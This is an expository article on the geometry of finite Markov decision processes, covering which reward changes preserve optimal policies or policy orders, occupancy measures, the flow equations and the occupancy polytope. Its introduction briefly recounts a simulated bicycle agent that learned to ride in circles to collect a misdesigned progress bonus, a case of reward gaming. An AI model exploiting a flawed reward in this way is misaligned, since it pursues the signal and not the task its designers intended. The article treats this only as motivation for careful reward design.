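# Occupancy-measure geometry of reward functions and the reward changes that preserve optimal policies

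## Markov decision processes and two senses of "same behaviour"

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task as a series of choices. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, is based on this model. The reward function sets the rewards and represents the goal of the task, and a learning algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

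Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best course of action, and neither do several less obvious changes. When there are finitely many states and actions and the environment follows fixed rules, we can state exactly which changes leave behaviour unchanged. Each policy corresponds to a point in a space of visit counts, and together these points fill a solid with flat sides. A reward function sets a direction in this space, and the best policies are those whose points lie farthest in that direction. We first need to define "the same behaviour" precisely, because it can mean more than one thing.

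### Why the question arises

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and that set always has many members. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards produce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. They add that the ambiguity is often harmless, because every reward that fits the data may lead to the same result in the intended use.

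How much it matters depends on the purpose. A wrong reward that yields the right actions is good enough for imitating an expert, but not for learning what a person actually prefers. Skalse and Abate (2024) mainly have the second use in mind in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The same difficulty comes up with large language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) presents a method that infers their objectives as a probability distribution over candidate rewards, since a single estimate would be overconfident.

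When a task gives rewards so rarely that learning is slow, its designer may add small bonuses along the way. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a bonus for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles because it earned the bonus while approaching the goal and received no penalty while moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to bonuses of the wrong form. A designer wants to know in advance which bonuses change only the speed of learning and which change the task.

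### Definitions

A finite MDP has finite sets of states and actions, a start distribution μ over the states, a reward function R and a discount γ strictly between 0 and 1. It also has transition probabilities, or dynamics, P(s' | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s' after action a in state s.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. This probability depends only on the current state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state.

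Running a policy produces a trajectory, an endless sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A reward t steps away is thus multiplied by γᵗ. Discounting also keeps the sum finite, because if no reward exceeds M in absolute value, no return exceeds M/(1−γ).

Four quantities follow from the return, where E stands for the average over chance in the dynamics and in the policy:

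- the expected return, J(π) = E[G], with the start state drawn from μ;
- the value of a state, V^π(s) = E[G], with the start fixed at s;
- the action value, Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s')], for an agent that takes a now and follows π afterwards;
- the advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which compares one action with the policy's usual conduct in that state.

Only J gives a policy a single score, the average of the state values weighted by the start distribution: J(π) = Σ μ(s) V^π(s).

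The optimal value V*(s) is the largest value that any policy attains from s, and it satisfies V*(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s') + γ V*(s')]. Replacing V^π with V* in the formula for the action value gives Q*, and the optimal advantage is A* = Q* − V*. Since V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s, a) over actions, A* is never positive. The slack of an action is −A*(s, a), the amount by which Q*(s, a) falls below V*(s), and an action is optimal exactly when its slack is zero.

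The reward here may depend on the next state s' as well as on s and a. Many textbooks drop s', which loses nothing when the dynamics are fixed, because a policy's expected return depends only on the average of R(s, a, s') over the next states. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A split reward of 4 for one and 0 for the other is then equivalent to a flat reward of 2. If the probability of the first state rises to 3/4, the split reward averages 3 and the flat one still averages 2. Skalse and Abate keep the dependence on s' because two rewards with the same averages are interchangeable only for a particular set of transition probabilities. Dropping s' would also rule out harmless changes that move reward between next states.

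### A two-state example

The running example is a Markov decision process with two states, x and y, and two actions, stay and go. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state, and go always moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 1/2, and the agent starts in x or y with equal probability. The reward R0 is 1 for staying in y and 0 for everything else.

There are four deterministic policies, named by the action in x and then the action in y: stay-stay, stay-go, go-stay and go-go. Under R0, an agent following go-stay earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 from y. From x, it earns nothing on the first step and then the same 2 discounted by 1/2, so the value of x is 1. The expected return is the average, 1.5. Stay-stay earns 2 from y and 0 from x, for an average of 1. Stay-go and go-go never stay in y, so they earn nothing.

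Go-stay is therefore the best policy, with V*(x) = 1 and V*(y) = 2. Staying in x for one step and then acting optimally is worth 0 + 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, so staying in x has slack 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Going from y and then acting optimally is also worth 1/2, so going from y has slack 2 − 1/2 = 3/2.

### Same optimal policies, or the same order

Two rewards have the same optimal policies if the same set of policies maximises expected return under both. They have the same policy order if they rank every pair of policies alike by expected return, ties included. Since the optimal policies are those at the top of the ranking, rewards with the same order have the same optimal policies, but rewards with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently.

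Even in a process with one state and three actions, two rewards can have the same optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose one reward gives 3, 2 and 1 for actions a, b and c, and another gives 3, 1 and 2. At γ = 1/2, the three deterministic policies have expected returns of 6, 4 and 2 under the first reward and 6, 2 and 4 under the second. Always choosing a is the only optimal policy in both cases, but always choosing b is better than always choosing c under the first reward and worse under the second.

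The policy order also includes policies that randomise, so two reward functions can rank all deterministic policies the same way and still have different policy orders. Suppose one reward function gives 3, 2 and 1 for actions a, b and c, and another gives 3, 2.5 and 1. Both rank a above b above c. But an agent that tosses a coin at each step to choose between a and c averages 2 per step, which equals b under the first reward function and is worse than b under the second.

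In the two-state process, a bicycle-style bonus separates the two standards. Take R0 and add a payment for each move from x to y, with no charge for moving back. The expected returns become:

| Policy | R0 | R0 with a bonus of 2 | R0 with a bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stay-go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go-stay | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| go-go | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With a bonus of 4, the best policy is go-go, which shuttles back and forth for ever and never collects the reward for staying in y. With a bonus of 2, go-stay is still best, but go-go moves from joint last to second. A bonus of b gives go-go an expected return of b and go-stay (b + 3)/2. Go-stay therefore remains optimal for any bonus below 3, but any positive bonus changes the order of the policies because it breaks the tie between stay-go and go-go.

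Which standard a designer needs depends on how reliably the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy. If it reliably does, only the set of optimal policies matters. In practice it often does not, and Skalse and colleagues (2023) suggest that it may then be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies. Even preserving the order does not guarantee that training produces the same policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that some order-preserving changes speed up learning, and so alter which policy an agent has reached after a fixed number of updates.

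The two standards differ only when the designer knows something about the reward to be changed. They coincide if the added term F must be safe for any original reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that F preserves the optimal policies of every reward if and only if it preserves the policy order of every reward. Suppose F preserves the optimal policies of every reward. One possible original reward is zero everywhere, which makes all policies optimal, so all policies must remain optimal under F alone. F therefore gives every policy the same expected return, and adding it to any reward shifts all the scores by one constant, which leaves their order unchanged. In the one-state case, the step from 3, 2, 1 to 3, 1, 2 adds 0, −1 and 1. This keeps the same action optimal for that starting reward, but adding the same term to a reward of zero makes c the only optimal action.

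Rewards have much more freedom over the top of the ranking than over the rest. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that any deterministic policy can be the only optimal one: pay 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. They also study the same two-state process, with each action named after the state it leads to, and compute which rankings of the four deterministic policies some reward can produce. Of the 24 strict rankings, only 12 are possible. The other 12 would violate an equation that holds for every reward whatsoever:

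3 J(stay-stay) + J(go-go) = 2 J(stay-go) + 2 J(go-stay)

Each column of the table satisfies it. For instance, no reward can rank both stay-go and go-stay above the other two policies, because the right-hand side would then exceed the left.

### Optimal from the start, or from every state

"Optimal" also has two meanings. A policy can be optimal from the start distribution, meaning that it maximises J, or optimal from every state, meaning that it takes only actions with zero slack in every state. Skalse and colleagues (2023) use the first definition. Skalse and Abate use the second, and observe that a policy can maximise J and still act badly in states it has no chance of visiting.

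Suppose the two-state process always starts in y. Under R0, go-stay and stay-stay then both maximise J, with a value of 2, because an agent that stays in y never acts in x. Only go-stay is optimal from every state. The choice of meaning can also decide whether two rewards count as equivalent. Let a second reward give 1 for staying in either state. With the start in y, the policies that maximise J are the same under both rewards: those that stay in y. But from x, the best action is to go under R0 and to stay under the second reward.

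The two meanings agree whenever every state has a positive probability of being the start state. J is then an average of the state values with positive weight on every state, so a policy maximises J only if it attains V* in every state. The two-state example meets this condition because it starts in each state with equal probability.

Both meanings apply to a single process. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses a stricter test, under which two rewards are equivalent only if they have the same optimal policies for all dynamics and all start distributions. This test suits a reward meant for use in many environments. For one known environment it is stricter than necessary, because it rules out changes that are harmless there, such as changing the reward for a transition that never occurs. In the two-state example, R0 could assign a reward of a million to choosing go in x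 and ending up in x without changing any policy's expected return.

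## Occupancy measures: how reward becomes a linear function

A reward affects the expected return only as often as the agent collects it. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often that is. It has one entry for each state-action pair, and later visits count for less:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here t = 0, 1, 2, …, and Pr is the probability when the agent follows the policy from the start distribution μ. The probabilities of the pairs sum to 1 at every step, so the entries of η sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

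We can interpret η without discounting. If the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step, the agent reaches step t with probability γᵗ, and η(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s before the process ends.

In the two-state example, an agent that follows go-stay from x goes once and then stays in y for ever. This adds 1 to the entry for (x, go) and 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1 to the entry for (y, stay). From y it only ever stays, which adds 2 to (y, stay). Each start has probability 1/2, so the entries are 0.5 and 1.5. The same calculation for the other policies gives:

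| Policy | (x, stay) | (x, go) | (y, stay) | (y, go) | Return under R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| stay-go | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| go-stay | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| go-go | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row sums to 2, which is 1/(1−γ) at γ = 1/2.

Some authors multiply η by 1−γ so that its entries sum to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) do this in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* and interpret the result as a probability distribution. Each entry is the probability of finding the agent at a given pair at a random time, where time t has probability (1−γ)γᵗ. The product of occupancy and reward is then (1−γ)J, as in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025). This scaling changes the constants in formulas but not the ranking of policies.

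### Return as a dot product

Suppose first that the reward depends only on s and a. We can regroup the expected return, which is a sum over time, into a sum over state-action pairs:

1. By definition, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[R(sₜ, aₜ)].
3. The average reward at step t weights each pair by its probability at that step: E[R(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).
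4. Swapping the sum over time with the sum over pairs collects everything that multiplies R(s, a). That factor is Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which is η(s, a).

The result is J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), the dot product η · R. Steps 2 and 4 rearrange infinite sums, which is valid because discounting keeps the sum of the terms' absolute values finite. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation.

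A reward that also depends on the next state needs a longer vector, with entries η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s'). The same four steps then give J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s') R(s, a, s'). When the dynamics are fixed, the longer vector adds no information about the policy, because η(s, a, s') = η(s, a) P(s' | s, a), a relation that *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses. We can therefore average the reward over next states and use the shorter vector. The longer vector is more useful when the dynamics are unknown, because it determines the transition probabilities as well as the policy. The players in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), for example, don't know their own transition probabilities.

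In the order used in the table, R0 is the vector (0, 0, 1, 0), so the return under R0 is the third entry of η. A bonus for each move from x to y adds the bonus times the second entry of η to the return, so go-go gains twice as much as go-stay.

The dot product also explains why the four returns satisfy 3 J(stay-stay) + J(go-go) = 2 J(stay-go) + 2 J(go-stay) under every reward. The occupancy vectors satisfy the same equation, with both sides equal to (3, 1, 3, 1). Taking the dot product of both sides with any R gives the equation for returns.

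Two policies with the same occupancy measure η therefore have the same return under every reward. If two policies' occupancy measures differ at some state-action pair, a reward of 1 for that pair and 0 for all others gives them different returns.

### Why the return is not linear in the policy

Take the policies that always go from x and stay in y with probability p. Their return under R0 is

J = 3p/(3 − p)

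The return is 0 at p = 0 and 1.5 at p = 1, as in the table. At p = 1/2 it is 0.6, whereas a linear function would give 0.75. The return is the product of p, the chance of staying on any one visit to y, and 3/(3 − p), the discounted number of visits to y. It is nonlinear in p because both factors depend on p.

Müller and Montúfar (2021) prove in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that, in general, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, each of degree at most the number of states. The return is linear in η because the entries of η already include the number of visits. The difficulty is now in determining which vectors are the occupancy measure of some policy.

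### The flow equations

Not every non-negative vector with the right sum will do. An agent can't be in y more often than it starts there or arrives there. Write d(s) = Σₐ η(s, a) for the total discounted visits to s. The first step contributes μ(s). At any later step, the agent must have come from somewhere:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s) = Σ Pr(sₜ = s', aₜ = a') P(s | s', a'), summed over all pairs (s', a')

Multiplying both sides by γᵗ⁺¹ and summing over t gives one equation for each state s:

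Σₐ η(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ η(s', a') P(s | s', a')

These are the flow equations. Visits to s equal the start probability of s plus γ times the discounted inflow from all pairs. For go-stay, the inflow to y is 0.5 from (x, go) and 1.5 from (y, stay), so the right-hand side for y is 0.5 + 1/2 · 2 = 1.5, which matches the table. The equations already imply that the entries sum to 1/(1−γ), because adding them over all states gives T = 1 + γT, where T is the sum of the entries.

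The converse also holds: every non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To prove it, take such a solution η and build a policy from it with the rule

π(a | s) = η(s, a) / Σ η(s, a'), where the sum runs over all actions a' in s

In a state where the sum is zero, choose the action probabilities arbitrarily. Then η(s, a) = π(a | s) d(s) for every pair, because in a state with d(s) = 0 non-negativity forces every η(s, a) to be zero as well. Substituting this into the flow equations gives

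d(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ d(s') p(s | s'), summed over all states s'

where p(s | s') is the chance of moving from s' to s under π.

The true visit counts of π also satisfy this system, so we only need to show that it has a single solution. Let e(s) be the difference between two solutions. The terms μ(s) cancel, leaving e(s) = γ Σ e(s') p(s | s'). Because the transition probabilities out of each s' sum to 1, taking absolute values and summing over all states shows that the total of |e(s)| is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the total must be zero. So d gives the true visit counts of π, and η = π(a | s) d(s) is its occupancy measure.

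The derivation of the flow equations does not assume that the action depends only on the current state, so the occupancy measure of an agent that remembers its whole history also satisfies them. By the converse, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure, and so has the same expected return under every reward. Considering only memoryless policies therefore excludes no achievable expected return.

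### Recovering the policy

The rule in the proof also recovers a policy from an occupancy measure, by dividing the visits to a state-action pair by the visits to its state. For stay-go, the entries for x are 1.5 and 0, so the agent stays in x with probability 1.5/1.5 = 1. Multiplying η by 1−γ doesn't change the policy, because the factor cancels. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has a stray factor of 1−γ in front of the fraction in its October 2023 preprint, which would make the action probabilities in each state sum to 1−γ instead of 1.

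The rule is undefined in a state that the agent never visits, because it divides zero by zero there. Wu and colleagues show that a policy has occupancy measure η exactly when it follows the rule in every visited state, whatever it does in the others. For example, if the two-state process always starts in y, stay-stay and go-stay both have the occupancy measure (0, 0, 2, 0), although they choose different actions in x. When every state has a positive start probability, d(s) is at least μ(s), so the rule is defined in every state. Policies and occupancy measures then match one to one, as Müller and Montúfar (2022) note in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*.

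Together, these results turn the search for an optimal policy into a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. In *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Liu and Li (2026) maximise η · R over all nonnegative η that satisfy the flow equations. The recovery rule then converts the best η into a policy. Müller and Montúfar trace the approach to work by Manne and De Ghellinck in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963.

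*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimal values V* as the shadow prices of this program's flow equations. A state's shadow price is the amount by which the best return would rise per unit of extra start probability in that state. Under R0, the shadow price is 1 for x and 2 for y.

How much this helps in practice depends on the problem. Writing down the program requires knowing the transition probabilities, and the program has one unknown per state-action pair. Methods for large systems instead adjust the weights of a neural network. Milosevic and Scherf point out that the map from weights to occupancy measures is highly non-convex, so a search over weights can still get stuck. But working directly with action probabilities is easier than the curved formula for J suggests. Müller and Montúfar show that a continuous path leads from any policy to an optimal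 one without the return ever falling.

### Averaging occupancy measures is not averaging policies

The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, because it has no negative entries and satisfies the flow equations. But it usually isn't the occupancy measure of the policy that averages the two original policies' action probabilities in each state.

The occupancy measures of stay-go and go-stay average to (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25), and the recovery rule turns this average into a policy that stays with probability 3/4 in both states. Averaging the two policies state by state instead gives a policy that stays with probability 1/2 in both states, and its occupancy measure is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Under R0, the policy that stays with probability 3/4 has a return of 0.75, halfway between the original policies' returns of 0 and 1.5, while the policy that stays with probability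 1/2 has a return of 0.5.

The difference comes from the weighting. Stay-go makes 1.5 of its 2 discounted visits to x, while go-stay makes only 0.5 there. Averaging the occupancy measures therefore gives stay-go's action in x (staying) three times the weight of go-stay's (leaving), whereas averaging the policies state by state weights the two actions equally. An agent can achieve the average occupancy by tossing a fair coin once, before the first step, to choose a policy and then following that policy for ever.

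If two policies differ in only one state, mixing their action probabilities traces the straight line between their occupancy measures, but not at a constant rate. For example, go-stay and go-go differ only in y. Choosing between their actions with equal probability at each visit to y gives the occupancy measure (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6), which is 60% of the way from go-stay to go-go. Müller and Montúfar give a formula for this rate in terms of the visits to the state where the policies differ.

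### The set of value functions has a different shape

A policy's value function can also be written as a vector, with one entry V^π(s) per state. For a fixed reward, the value functions of all policies form a set that is easy to confuse with the set of occupancy measures. The set of value functions depends on the reward but not on the start distribution, while the set of occupancy measures depends on the start distribution but not on the reward.

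The set of occupancy measures is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) show in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* that the set of value functions need not be convex. It is a polytope in the broad sense of a finite union of convex polytopes, and it can cross itself.

The two-state process can produce such a case. Under R0 its value functions fill a triangle. Now let the reward be 1 for going from x, −3 for going from y and 0 for staying. With the value of x listed first, go-stay has values (1, 0) and stay-go has values (0, −3). Their average is (0.5, −1.5), but no policy has those values. Under a policy that did, staying in x would be worth 1/2 · 0.5 = 0.25 and going would be worth 1 + 1/2 · (−1.5) = 0.25, so any mixture of the two would make x worth 0.25, not 0.5. The full set of value functions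 consists of two triangles that touch only at (0, −2).

An agent that tosses a coin once at the start and then follows either go-stay or stay-go has the values (0.5, −1.5), but it has to remember the result of the toss. The memoryless policy that stays with probability 3/4 has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected return, −0.5, but its values in the two states are 1/6 and −7/6. A memoryless policy can match the expected return of an agent with memory, averaged over a given start distribution, but not always its value from each state.

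## The polytope of occupancy measures and why some optimal policy is at a corner

The set of all occupancy measures is defined by the flow equations and the condition that no entry is negative. Each flow equation is linear, so its solutions form a flat set, like a line in a plane or a plane in space. Each condition η(s, a) ≥ 0 keeps only one side of a flat boundary. The resulting set is bounded because its entries are non-negative and sum to 1/(1−γ). A bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a convex polytope, the general form of a convex polygon or flat-sided solid, so the set of occupancy measures is called the occupancy polytope.

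### Its dimension

An occupancy measure has |S||A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions, and it satisfies |S| flow equations. If none of the equations is redundant, their solutions form a space of dimension |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1).

To check for redundancy, move every term with η to the left-hand side, multiply the equation for each state s by some number c(s), and add the equations up. If one of them were redundant, some choice of numbers, not all zero, would make the left-hand side vanish for every η. The coefficient of each η(s, a) would then be zero, which means

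c(s) = γ Σ P(s' | s, a) c(s'), summed over all next states s'

At the state s where c(s) is largest in absolute value, the right-hand side is γ times an average of values of c, so its absolute value is at most γ|c(s)|. Since γ is below 1, c(s) must be zero. All the other values are then zero too, so no equation is redundant.

The polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1) if it contains a point whose entries are all positive, because any small enough step from that point that satisfies the flow equations stays in the polytope. If each state can be reached under some policy, then a policy that gives every action a positive probability reaches every state, and its occupancy measure is such a point. Müller and Montúfar obtain the same dimension from the derivatives of the map from policies to occupancy measures. Each state that no policy can reach lowers the dimension by |A| − 1, because its |A| entries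 are always zero and its flow equation becomes redundant.

### The two-state example in the plane

The two-state example has four entries and two flow equations, so its polytope is two-dimensional. Let the coordinates be u = η(x, go) and v = η(y, go). The agent starts in x with probability 1/2 and arrives there by staying in x or going from y, so the flow equation for x is

η(x, stay) + u = 1/2 + 1/2 · (η(x, stay) + v)

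This gives η(x, stay) = 1 + v − 2u. By symmetry, η(y, stay) = 1 + u − 2v. Requiring all four entries to be non-negative gives the inequalities u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, 2u ≤ 1 + v and 2v ≤ 1 + u. They enclose a kite with corners at (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1/2), symmetric about the line u = v. Its corners are the four deterministic policies, and on each side there is one action that the agent never takes:

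| Side | From | To | Action never taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | stay-stay (0, 0) | go-stay (1/2, 0) | go in y |
| 2u = 1 + v | go-stay (1/2, 0) | go-go (1, 1) | stay in x |
| 2v = 1 + u | go-go (1, 1) | stay-go (0, 1/2) | stay in y |
| u = 0 | stay-go (0, 1/2) | stay-stay (0, 0) | go in x |

The four boundary lines cross at six points, two of which lie outside the kite. At one of those two, (0, −1), both entries for x would be zero, which is impossible because the agent starts in x half the time. At each of the kite's four corners, one entry for x and one for y are zero, so the agent takes only one action in each state.

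The return under R0 is η(y, stay), which is 1 + u − 2v in these coordinates. Points with the same return lie on a line of slope 1/2. The line for a return of 0 runs along the side from stay-go to go-go. As the return rises, the line moves down and to the right. It last touches the kite at (1/2, 0), the corner for go-stay, so go-stay is the optimal policy, with a return of 1.5.

The kite's diagonals cross at (1/4, 1/4), halfway between stay-go and go-stay and a quarter of the way from stay-stay to go-go. This crossing corresponds to the equation that relates the four returns under every reward.

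### Every corner is a deterministic policy

A corner is a point of the polytope that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. Suppose an occupancy measure η visits m states but has more than m positive entries, so that the agent randomises somewhere. We can show that η is not a corner:

1. Look for a change δ that alters only the positive entries of η and preserves the flow equations. For each state s, this requires Σₐ δ(s, a) = γ Σ δ(s', a') P(s | s', a').
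2. This holds automatically in any state that η never visits. The state has no positive entries of its own, and no pair with a positive entry can lead to it. Only m equations remain.
3. There are more than m unknowns and only m equations, all with zero on the right-hand side once we collect the terms. Such a system always has a solution δ that is not zero.
4. For a small enough ε, both η + εδ and η − εδ have no negative entries, so both are in the polytope. The point η lies halfway between them.

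A corner therefore has at most m positive entries, where m ≤ |S| is the number of visited states. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, and the agent always takes the same action there. We can choose any fixed action for the unvisited states, so every corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy.

Conversely, the occupancy measure η of a deterministic policy π is never a mixture of two others. Suppose η is a mixture of occupancy measures η₁ and η₂, both with positive weight. Wherever η is zero, η₁ and η₂ are too, because neither has negative entries. So η₁ puts weight only on states that π visits, and only on π's action there. The rule for recovering a policy from η₁ can therefore return π. Since a policy has only one occupancy measure, η₁ = η, and likewise η₂ = η.

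Wu and colleagues prove the converse in essentially this way. For the other direction, they use the known theorem that every reward has a deterministic optimal policy. The counting argument above does not depend on that theorem, so we can use it below to prove the theorem.

The polytope usually has far more corners than sides. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has dimension 30 and at most 40 sides, one for each inequality. But there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, and each one's occupancy measure is a separate corner if every state has a positive start probability.

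A corner of the polytope can have a return that is neither the lowest nor the highest under a particular reward. Under R0, the returns of all policies fill the interval from 0 to 1.5, and stay-stay has a return of 1. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives a more extreme example with two decisions. The first action leads to one of m states, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the agent then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. The 2ᵐ deterministic ways to make the second choice all have different expected total rewards. For m = 10, these 1,024 totals are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so all but two lie strictly between the lowest and the highest.

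### Some optimal policy is at a corner

Let R be any reward and η any occupancy measure that is not a corner. The proof above gives a direction δ, which we can reverse if necessary so that moving along it does not lower the return. The entries of δ sum to zero because the total of an occupancy measure is fixed, so at least one of them is negative. We move along δ until a positive entry of η reaches zero. The new point has fewer positive entries and at least the same return. If it is not a corner, we repeat the step. There are finitely many entries to remove, so we must eventually stop, and we can stop only at a corner.

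In the two-state example, the policy that tosses a coin in both states lies at u = v = 1/2 and has a return of 0.5 under R0.

- Raising u increases the return until η(x, stay) reaches zero at (3/4, 1/2). The agent now always goes from x and stays in y with probability 0.6, for a return of 0.75.
- Only movement along the side 2u = 1 + v is now possible. Moving towards smaller v increases the return until v reaches zero at (1/2, 0), where the policy is go-stay and the return is 1.5.

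So for every policy, some deterministic policy has at least as high a return. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them has the highest return among them, and no other policy can exceed it. That deterministic policy is therefore optimal.

A policy that randomises can also be optimal. If R0 gains a bonus of 3 for each move from x to y, the threshold at which go-stay stops being the only best policy, the return becomes 1 + 4u − 2v. This equals 3 at both (1/2, 0) and (1, 1), and everywhere on the side between them. An agent that always goes from x is then optimal whatever it does in y, even if it randomises there. But randomising here never raises the return above that of the best deterministic policy. It can do so if the agent faces additional constraints or cannot tell some states apart, because the best choice may then not be at a corner of this polytope.

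According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), d'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne published the first linear programs for Markov decision processes in 1960, d'Epenoux for discounted rewards and the other two for average rewards. The unknowns in Manne's *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* are joint probabilities of a state and a decision, the average-reward counterpart of the occupancy measure. Derman continued this work in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962). Müller and Montúfar cite Derman's 1970 book for the result that the corners of the polytope correspond to deterministic policies.

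### The full set of optima is a face

A face of a polytope is the set of its points at which some linear function is largest. Since the return is linear in η, the optimal occupancy measures for a given reward form a face. A face of dimension 0 is called a vertex, a face of dimension 1 is called an edge, and a face with one dimension less than the polytope is called a facet (Luo and Pappas, 2026, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*). The whole polytope is also a face, because every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere.

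We can describe each face by a list of permitted actions, with at least one for each state. For any such list, the occupancy measures that use only permitted actions form a face. This is because, if the reward is 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest, the return is 0 for policies that never take a forbidden action in a state they visit, and negative for all other policies.

Every face also has this form. Let F be the set of optimal occupancy measures for some reward, and permit an action in a state if at least one point of F uses it there. (In states that no point of F visits, we can permit any actions, because an agent using only permitted actions never reaches those states.) Averaging points of F gives an optimal occupancy measure η̄ that uses every permitted action in the states F visits. Let ζ be any other occupancy measure that uses only permitted actions. We can extend the line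 from ζ to η̄ slightly beyond η̄ without leaving the polytope, because η̄ is positive at every entry that could fall. If ζ had a lower return than η̄, the return would keep rising beyond η̄ and exceed the maximum. So ζ is also optimal, and F contains every occupancy measure that uses only permitted actions.

As before, the dimension of a face is the number of permitted actions minus 1, summed over the states that the agent can visit using permitted actions. At a corner, there is one permitted action in each such state. On an edge, the agent has a choice between two actions in a single state, so the policies at the edge's two ends can be chosen to differ only in that state. Luo and Pappas prove this for average costs instead of discounted rewards, assuming that under every policy the process eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. *Absorbing Markov Decision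 Processes* (2025) characterises the faces for absorbing processes, which run until they reach an end state.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner along edges. On the occupancy polytope, each move changes the action in one state. In the kite, the method can go from stay-stay to go-stay in one move, but going from stay-go to go-stay takes two, because the straight line between those corners crosses the interior.

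### The shape when every state is always visited

In a single state, the possible action probabilities form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A policy consists of one point from each state's simplex, and these points can be chosen independently, so the set of all policies is a product of simplices. With two actions per state, the product is a square for two states and a cube for three. For two states, one with three actions and the other with two, it is a triangular prism.

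Müller and Montúfar prove that if every policy visits every state, the occupancy polytope has the same combinatorial shape as this product, meaning that it has the same number of faces of each dimension and they fit together in the same way. This holds because policies and occupancy measures then match one to one, and η(s, a) is zero exactly when the policy assigns probability zero to action a in state s.

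*Algebraic Optimization of Sequential Decision Problems* (Dressler, Garrote-López and colleagues, 2022) draws the polytope for a process with three states, two actions and an equal chance of starting in each state. It is a distorted cube. Its 8 corners correspond to the deterministic policies. Each of its 12 edges connects two policies that differ in only one state, and each of its 6 faces contains the policies that never take a particular action in a particular state. The two faces that exclude different actions in the same state never meet, because the agent can start in that state and must take one of the two actions there.

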